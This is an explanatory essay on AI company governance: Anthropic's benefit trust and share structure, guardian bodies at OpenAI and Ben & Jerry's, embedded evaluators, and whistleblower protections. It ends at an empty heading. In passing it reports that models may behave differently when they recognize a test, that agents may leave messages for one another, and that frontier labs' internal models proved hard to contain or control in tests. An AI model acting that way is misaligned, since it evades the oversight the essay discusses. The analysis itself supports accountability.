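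That list of reasons doesn't seem to include dismissal without cause. If the board removed Dario Amodei as chief executive because it had lost confidence in him, he might keep his vote among the founders and still help choose three of the seven directors.

Once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, the Class F share disappears and ordinary shareholders elect the three directors. Shareholders still won't be able to change the board quickly because, according to KSL, the directors will then divide into three groups, with only one group up for election each year. Companies used to adopt this arrangement to fend off hostile takeovers. The trust will continue to choose most of the directors, so it should become more powerful as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

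A rule that ends the founders' control when they leave partly addresses the objection to permanent founder votes, but it doesn't help if they stay and their judgment gets worse. Anthropic's seven founders were fairly young when they started the company in 2021, and at least three of them could easily remain for decades.

### What the trust can and can't do

The LTBT chooses four of the seven directors, but according to Popular AI, the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise, but they don't approve new models or decide what Claude will refuse to do. If they think a release is reckless, they have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them with people who agree.

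Before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. It can presumably do so mostly through its directors, who need advance notice because they can't stop a deal after it closes.

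The trust also needs to fill its seats to keep its majority. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust still hadn't replaced him. According to loops, that left three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three elected by shareholders (the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, an investor). Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

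So if the board had split evenly over a risky release that summer, with the trust's three directors against it, Dario Amodei could have approved it. He presumably couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion fails, so he would have kept his job. For several months the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board but hadn't done so. It could have appointed a fourth director at any time, so the delay may mean only that the trustees didn't expect an urgent disagreement. But they would most need the fourth vote in a crisis they hadn't expected.

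Anthropic's structure also exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independence. If one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors, Nasdaq calls the company "controlled" and doesn't require the committee that nominates directors to be fully independent. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. This probably has little effect on the four seats that the trust fills itself. For the other three, a founder helps pick the candidates, and the founders' votes then elect them. The exemption was designed for companies with a dominant owner, so it is an odd fit for a company whose controlling body is supposed to be independent of management.

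### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither the founders nor the investors choose them. In October 2026 four of the seats were filled:

- **Neil "Buddy" Shah**, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- **Richard Fontaine** runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
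- **Ben Bernanke**, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- **Christopher Stubbs**, a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the government on national security, joined in October. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. Two others, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, left when the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, according to Anthropic. Cuéllar was no longer a trustee by October. A third original trustee, Paul Christiano, left in 2024 to work for the US government and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

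High turnover makes it harder for trustees to learn enough about the company to challenge it, but it also makes it harder for the founders to fill the trust with old friends. The mix of expertise is more worrying. Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four are strong on the last three, but none of them became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The fifth seat would be an obvious place for someone who has spent years on AI safety.

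The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, unlike the OpenAI Foundation's directors, whose charity gets richer when the company does. But no attorney general oversees them as California's and Delaware's oversee the Foundation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust, describes it as a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim instead of benefiting particular people. Such a trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected their job. The company and groups of shareholders who have owned enough of it for long enough can enforce the trust's terms, but the public can't. Those who can are more likely to complain that the trust is doing too much than that it's doing too little.

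### Who can overrule or end the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't give the percentages required. Critics objected, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked.

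Some percentages later emerged from the company's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the powers of each class of shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* explains that the threshold for changing the provisions on the trust would rise a year after the last phase of the trust's powers began in November 2024. From November 2025, there were two routes to changing them. According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, one depended on 75% of the founders' voting shares and the other on 85% of the voting power. The often-repeated figure of 85% refers only to the second route.

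Besides the shareholders' votes, changing those provisions required approval from at least 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that meant six directors, so at least three of the trust's four would have had to agree.

The 85% figure is also out of date, because the old rules counted the votes of share classes that investors held while the company was private, and the listing replaced those classes with the present five. By early October 2026, after another round of amendments, the certificate already gave shareholders no way to override the trust, loops found. They could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes. Delaware law also normally gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter change that would harm its special rights. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it could vote down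 an attempt to strip that share of its powers.

Any power to overrule the trust without its consent must therefore come mainly from the trust's own governing agreement. That agreement was secret until October 26, when Anthropic filed it with the prospectus, together with an agreement among the founders. Mowshowitz thinks the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is only his interpretation, but it fits the new share classes well. Employees received Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters, and it would be strange to create a share class for them unless those matters were important. On this reading, the founders can't get rid of the trust alone, despite their 50.1%, and investors can't do it however many shares they buy.

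Anthropic has also planned for the trust's Class T share ending up in other hands. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. This safeguard is fairly weak, because the new holder would choose most of the directors, and directors of a public benefit corporation have a lot of freedom to balance its purpose against profit.

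Whether the employees are a good safeguard depends on what the founders want to do. If the founders wanted to abolish the trust so that they could release models with less testing, many employees might refuse to support this, because Anthropic has attracted people who care about safety, and they would know what was going on. But an employee who quit in protest to join a rival would lose their vote, so the people who objected most strongly would have to stay to use theirs.

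The trust would find it much harder to win a fight over the chief executive. If its directors dismissed Dario Amodei over something they couldn't fully explain in public, the other founders might well side with him, and so might most of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, as OpenAI's staff did with Altman. Anthropic's employees could back him by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had no formal power and had to threaten to resign.

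## Whether mission guardians give way to profit or overreach

Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation are mission guardians. They can appoint directors and are meant to protect the company's public purpose instead of investors' returns. Some critics expect guardians to give in whenever the mission gets expensive. Others worry that guardians who answer to nobody will do something drastic that hurts both the mission and the investors.

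### The case that guardians give way

The study by Lévesque, a law professor writing for the AI Now Institute, supports the first criticism. It compares Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which have different legal structures but nearly the same stated missions. If legal structure constrained them, they should have behaved differently from one another when money and mission conflicted. Lévesque finds that all three ended up following the market.

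She attributes this to the cost of AI. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, even though its revenue reached $33.2 billion. A company that can't pay for its next model out of its own income has to keep investors happy. In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the study, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the mission further, although they also bring stricter disclosure rules and let activists buy shares.

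Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School reached a similar conclusion from corporate governance theory. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), he and Lucian Bebchuk argued that directors favor shareholders because shareholders elect them and their pay often depends on the share price. Guardians are supposed to be free of both incentives. But after OpenAI's crisis, Tallarita argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much cash.

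Employees who own shares add to the pressure. A Harvard Law Review note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure.

OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits and tell them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Then the Japanese investor SoftBank made new funding conditional on removing the cap, and OpenAI removed it in 2025. The nonprofit's directors, who were supposed to put the mission first, went along with this.

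Still, Anthropic has not always followed the market. It gave up Pentagon business when it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance. It has also turned away companies under Chinese control, according to *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026). These decisions may have helped its reputation, but it lost customers. They don't show that the trust works, because Anthropic's executives wanted to make them anyway, and a guardian's influence is visible only when it disagrees with the managers.

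### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

The second criticism comes from Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They know of only three companies that have taken money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians with a sharply conflicting mission overrule those investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The clothing company Patagonia doesn't qualify because it has a mission-driven owner but no outside investors. The drug company Novo Nordisk has outside investors, but the foundation that controls it largely shares their interest in profit.

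When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let Ben & Jerry's keep a board of eleven. Nine of the directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board was responsible for the social mission of Ben & Jerry's and could block uses of the brand that it considered damaging. Unilever controlled money and operations and appointed the chief executive.

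For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of the businessman who sold its ice cream in Israel, because he also sold it in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Israeli law didn't let him sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements, so the board's demand would in practice have meant leaving Israel.

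At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value, though it had also just published disappointing results. In June 2022 it gave the licensee the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements indefinitely. The board sued, settled, and sued again. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, which imposed term limits that forced out the board's chair and two other directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct, and the former directors went to court over the changes.

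Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.) They blame a lack of accountability. Investors can't replace the guardians, and nobody can design a bonus for benefiting society because people can't agree on how to measure the benefit. The result depends heavily on who the guardians are. Kevin Frazier, speaking to Stokel-Walker about Anthropic's five trustees, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

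The Ben & Jerry's board failed only partly because it overreached. It also lacked the power to win the fight it started, because Unilever could still give away the Israeli business. In the settlement, the board did get Unilever to promise to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and provide $5 million for human rights groups, but the two sides soon disagreed over both promises.

Their cause was also far from the company's original mission, which was mostly about sustainability, charity and ingredients. If an AI company's guardians delayed a dangerous model, they would be acting roughly as investors had been warned to expect. But "benefit all of humanity" is much vaguer than an ice cream company's list of social priorities, and future guardians could use it to justify almost any cause.

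### Whether OpenAI's crisis was overreach

Fried and Reiter count the attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 as the second case of double trouble. When an executive protested that the directors couldn't have a duty to let OpenAI collapse, one director answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Investors came close to losing everything. Altman stayed, and several of the people most worried about safety left. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had reasons other than safety, but they think the dismissal made OpenAI less safe either way.

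The same events support the first criticism, because the guardians overrode the investors on a Friday and gave way to investors and staff by the following Wednesday. Overreaching and giving way can be two stages of one failure, in which guardians use a legal power without enough allies to sustain the decision.

Two of the three companies had public breakdowns, but the three arrangements have run for about 35 years between them, and most of those years passed without a public fight. Private disputes also leave little evidence, whether the guardian wins or gives in. The Ben & Jerry's board said in a lawsuit that it had persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory fourteen years earlier, in 2008. Outsiders learned from the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), who testified about it, that the committee had delayed models.

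### Giving investors a way out

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI is more exposed to overreach than Anthropic, mainly because its investors have no way to end the arrangement.

| Company | Guardians, who choose their own successors | What they control | Investors' way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, from 2000 | Nine of the eleven directors | Social mission and brand | None, except to sell or spin off the company |
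| OpenAI | The Foundation's directors | Appointing every company director, and safety decisions | None |
| Anthropic | The trustees | Electing four of seven directors | A supermajority vote, when Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 |

In an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that OpenAI's current directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy". But he thinks a governance structure has to work for decades, including under later directors who get on less well with management.

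He prefers Anthropic's "kill switch", his and Reiter's name for the supermajority vote, because guardians who know that investors can remove them won't overreach. He expects them to drop a plan that investors strongly dislike.

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, had made the same prediction and considered it a flaw. It warned that even if shareholders never used their power, the threat could stop the trustees from doing anything shareholders disliked. Fried and Reiter recommend the exit as a protection for investors, but concede that it makes guardians less able to protect the mission. They write that they don't know whether society would be better off with guardians investors can't remove.

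Investors will decide whether to use the exit according to how much the guardians' caution costs them. Suppose they would get rid of the guardians over any decision that cost them more than $50 billion. The guardians could then block a $5 billion product for a silly reason, but not a $100 billion product, even if it had a 10% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to everyone else, an expected loss of $500 billion. The most capable models are likely to be both the most valuable and the most dangerous, so the exit would tend to remove the protection when people needed it most.

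Investors' power to override the guardians would do less harm if it were slow to use. If investors needed six months to organize a vote, guardians could still hold back a dangerous model for several months while the company worked on safeguards. Alternatively, investors could have the power to remove individual guardians but not to abolish their office, and someone independent could choose the replacements. This would deal with a reckless guardian while keeping oversight of the company in place.

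Anthropic may no longer have the exit that Fried and Reiter recommended. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees now hold the power to overrule the trust, investors have lost their protection against reckless trustees. The trustees would also have to worry about being overruled by the founders, including the chief executive they are supposed to help supervise.

Even a well-designed guardian has limited effect on its own. Fried and Reiter point out that if one or two companies pass up a profitable but dangerous opportunity, rivals without guardians will rush to take it. This may also explain some of Lévesque's findings, since competing companies could behave alike even if their guardians were doing their best.

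### Weaker promises

In 2025 and 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI loosened some of their safety commitments, which gave their guardians a chance to object. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more dangerous. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the world could end up less safe.

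Anthropic's rules required the board to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The trustees could therefore have objected, and the directors they had chosen could have voted no. None of them is publicly known to have done so. They may have given in to commercial pressure or found Anthropic's argument convincing, as many people who worry about AI do. They may also have won changes to the draft. Outsiders can't tell, because they can see the old and new policies but not the discussions that led from one to the other.

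In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Its Safety and Security Committee already had the authority to oversee the company's safety practices, so it could have resisted the change. OpenAI doesn't publish the committee's deliberations, and it is unclear whether any member tried.

Google, which has no guardian, had dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance that February. Three companies, each with a different structure, thus weakened a prominent promise within about a year. This is good evidence for Lévesque's view that structure alone doesn't hold a company to its mission, but it isn't conclusive, because a company can weaken a promise without behaving worse. OpenAI also adopted its stricter rules for pausing training runs in this period, though there is no public sign that the SSC demanded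 them.

### The missing word "safely"

In its tax filings, OpenAI's nonprofit used to describe its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the newer wording leaves out "safely". The company's charter still contains the word, though only in a sentence about research and other work that the company "may" support.

Fried told Gioino that the change was "not that consequential", and he is probably right about its legal effect. But the episode reflects badly on the guardians. A charity's directors are responsible for its tax return, so they either approved the new wording or paid little attention to how their organization described its purpose. Officials outside OpenAI were the ones who insisted on a binding rule that safety comes before profit.

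Outsiders noticed the change because American charities have to make their tax returns public. The returns don't show why the wording changed or whether any director objected.

### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking abilities, looks more encouraging. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against a general release because of the large increase in capabilities. Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. The company released its first Mythos-class model to the public in June 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Constantin reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months.

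If the trustees did encourage the limited release, as reported, this is the best evidence so far that the trust has influenced a decision about a model. But encouraging a company to be cautious is much easier than forcing it to be. Anthropic presented the decision as its own, and nothing public suggests that Amodei wanted a wider release and the trustees talked him out of it. The limited release is consistent with the trust having been decisive, mildly helpful or irrelevant.

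Under the rules Anthropic had adopted by 2025, the trustees were to receive its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company released it, which gave them a chance to form their own opinion. It is much harder to find out what they advised because, as loops points out, the trust doesn't have to make public filings. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary from the trustees. But it is awkward to criticize a company in a report it publishes, and a yearly commentary can't replace a record of particular decisions.

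Other guardians are more open about sensitive matters. The Federal Reserve, which Anthropic trustee Ben Bernanke ran for eight years, announces how each member of its committee voted on interest rates and publishes minutes three weeks later. The trust and the SSC could similarly publish which models they reviewed, what they recommended and whether the company agreed, leaving out details that would help hackers or competitors. Investors could then tell early if a guardian was overreaching, and the public could tell if it never objected to anything.

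## Evaluators and employees who can see inside

Boards, regulators and journalists need information from people who see a company's work up close to hold it accountable. At frontier AI developers, those people are the employees and, since autumn 2026, a few outside evaluators whom the companies have let in.

### Evaluation, audit, inspection and whistleblowing

An audit normally compares a company's conduct with a standard that somebody else wrote, although people often use the word for any outside check on an AI company. An evaluator tests models or procedures to find out how dangerous they are, often without an agreed standard. An inspector has a legal right to enter the company, and a whistleblower is usually an employee.

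| | Who chooses the questions | Who usually pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The evaluator, within limits the company accepts | Donors, the company or both | The evaluator, after the company has removed its secrets |
| Audit | Whoever wrote the standard | The company | The auditor gives an opinion, but the details usually stay private |
| Inspection | The government | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The government, as far as the law allows |
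| Whistleblowing | The employee | The employee, if the company retaliates | The employee, at some legal risk |

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has been careful to distinguish its testing from auditing and oversight. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

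Outside testers used to see a model mainly in the weeks before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has let outside teams test early versions of its models with their own methods since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these teams examined hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work, among other things.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from an organization that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explains why checking a finished model isn't enough. A model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it. No check on a finished model could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, for example, because it happened during testing. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.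 And a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Altman made a similar promise on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

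Six days later, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organizations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks that evaluators have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on what they find.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six METR staff now work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

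| Evaluator | Staff and time | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; the first assessment took 11 weeks | Internal tools and data, and interviews with staff | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Saved versions of a model from one very large training run, with the records of that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
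| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | As for METR at OpenAI; Apollo also needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, of what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, including their written reasoning, and selected tests | As for METR at OpenAI; Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
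| Goodfire at OpenAI | A continuing collaboration | The inner workings of models | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publishes some findings |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the assessors can read employees' Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

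If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried engineer therefore can't confide in the evaluators, even though they may be the only outsiders in the building who would understand the problem.

Redaction is harder to judge because some of what evaluators see would help hackers or competitors, so any company would insist on removing it. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and can take complaints to it directly, which gives the committee a source of information besides OpenAI's managers.

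Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that hackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company is training a model carelessly, because the public might want to object while training continues.

METR takes no payment for its work at Anthropic, and neither does Transluce at OpenAI, though both get free computing. METR can afford this because it says it has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Some of the other arrangements would have trouble meeting the open letter's conditions. Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture, which has a large business helping companies adopt Claude, as an evaluator. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks like contract research for OpenAI. But he cites a report that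 Goodfire turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI, which suggests it values its independence.

AI companies can end outside evaluators' access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses. OpenAI wouldn't have to revoke anything, because its pilots with Apollo and Transluce will expire. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, so it will probably be negotiating for that while it writes up its first findings. That could lead even a scrupulous evaluator to soften some of its wording.

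### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first assessment from inside Anthropic on November 5. Its staff had spent 11 weeks studying only how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staffing.

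METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's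 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Only someone with both versions could have noticed this modest discrepancy. Nobody has shown that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but a company has little reason to point out a discrepancy like this.

Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. Trusting METR is better than having to trust Anthropic,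 but other researchers can't check METR's conclusions.

METR also can't make Anthropic do anything about them. NPR reports that the findings led some people to call for new regulation of AI that builds its own successors. If such rules are adopted, the assessment will have mattered a great deal. So far it has provided information and an independent judgment, and others would have to impose any consequences.

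### Examiners with the law behind them

Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors makes his plan sound stronger than it is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, keeps examiners at the largest ones all year. They have a legal right to look into all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a crime, and the agency can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its managers.

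The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at American nuclear power plants. Its rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which the company can't refuse or withdraw. The commission moves inspectors to another plant after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. It can also order a reactor to shut down.

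Banks and nuclear operators pay most of the cost of their own supervision through fees, so taking a company's money doesn't always threaten an inspector's independence. It does much less harm when the company can't choose the inspector, set the questions or stop paying, but AI companies can currently do all three.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it publishes its conclusions. Bank examination reports are confidential, so customers usually don't find out when examiners are worried about their bank. Secrecy makes sense for banks, since a frank report could start a run. AI companies have no depositors who could panic, so they have a weaker case for secrecy.

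Legal power is also no use if officials hesitate to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had identified many of the problems but hadn't pushed hard enough to get them fixed.

### Non-disparagement terms and the right to warn

Employees see far more than any evaluator, but they have often been unable to talk about it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or disclose the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, declined to sign. He estimated that the shares he risked losing made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

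Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, and it released most former employees from the promise. The threat could still have worked, because people who expect to lose their savings tend to keep quiet. The secrecy also meant that outsiders couldn't tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had signed.

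That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signers asked companies to drop such agreements, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of AI's risks weren't regulated.

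California addressed part of this in its AI safety law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would go further but isn't law.

| | SB 53 | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
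| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | A substantial and specific danger to the public or national security, a breach of federal law on AI, or a security gap that could let someone steal the technology |
| Whom they can tell | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people inside the company |

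SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and brief their directors every quarter. The briefings give directors some information that hasn't passed through the chief executive, which OpenAI's board badly needed in 2023.

But SB 53 protects only a narrow group. An engineer who maintains servers and notices agents leaving messages for one another may not count as someone responsible for safety. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer only for reporting a breach of some law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees have to judge whether their concern meets that threshold before they know whether the law will protect them. Neither SB 53 nor the federal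 bill is designed to protect people who go to a journalist.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its employees another protection, because federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against staff who report that investors have been misled. If Anthropic told investors that it tested its models thoroughly, an employee with good reason to think this was false could report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Employees could make use of this protection, although it is odd that they might be better protected for reporting a misleading prospectus than for reporting a dangerous model.

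### How shares can keep employees quiet

Employees can lose a lot of money by speaking out, even if no contract penalizes it. Suppose a researcher owns $5 million in shares and will receive another $5 million over the next few years if she stays. If a public warning would lower the share price by 5% and has a 30% chance of getting her fired, her expected loss is about $1.9 million, mostly from the shares she hasn't received yet. She would bear this loss alone, though nearly all the benefit of the warning would go to other people.

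An employee's shares may also affect what she believes. It is uncomfortable to think that the company making you rich is endangering everyone, and there is usually a respectable argument that it isn't. The employees who wanted Altman back in 2023 also had a financial reason to.

Wealth can also make people freer to speak, because a researcher who has sold enough shares to live on has much less to fear from dismissal. Once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares on the stock market, the money they have already earned will give them less reason to keep quiet, though the shares they have yet to receive will still give them one. Paying safety staff more in cash and less in shares would reduce the problem, but it would make those jobs less attractive when the company is growing fast.

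### Dissent in 2026

Employees have become more outspoken since the *Right to Warn* letter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) acknowledged that many of the company's staff, and some of its senior leaders, had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. This dissent was fairly safe because Anthropic's leadership broadly agreed with it.

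Some AI company employees resigned in September. A resignation draws attention, but outsiders often learn only that something is wrong, because former employees must still keep company secrets. The company also loses a critic who knew where to look for problems. Resigning is most useful when the person can publicly explain why, or when enough colleagues leave together to slow the work.

On November 24 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said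 it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

"Many" is vague, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But employees at two rival companies described similar problems, and neither company denied them when it replied. These are also the models that outsiders know least about. Transluce will have access to at least one internal OpenAI model, but its contract prevents it from publishing what it finds. If the employees are right, the public will have learned about the danger from staff who took a personal risk, while the evaluators OpenAI invited to examine such models were not allowed to publish their results.

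### The false police tip

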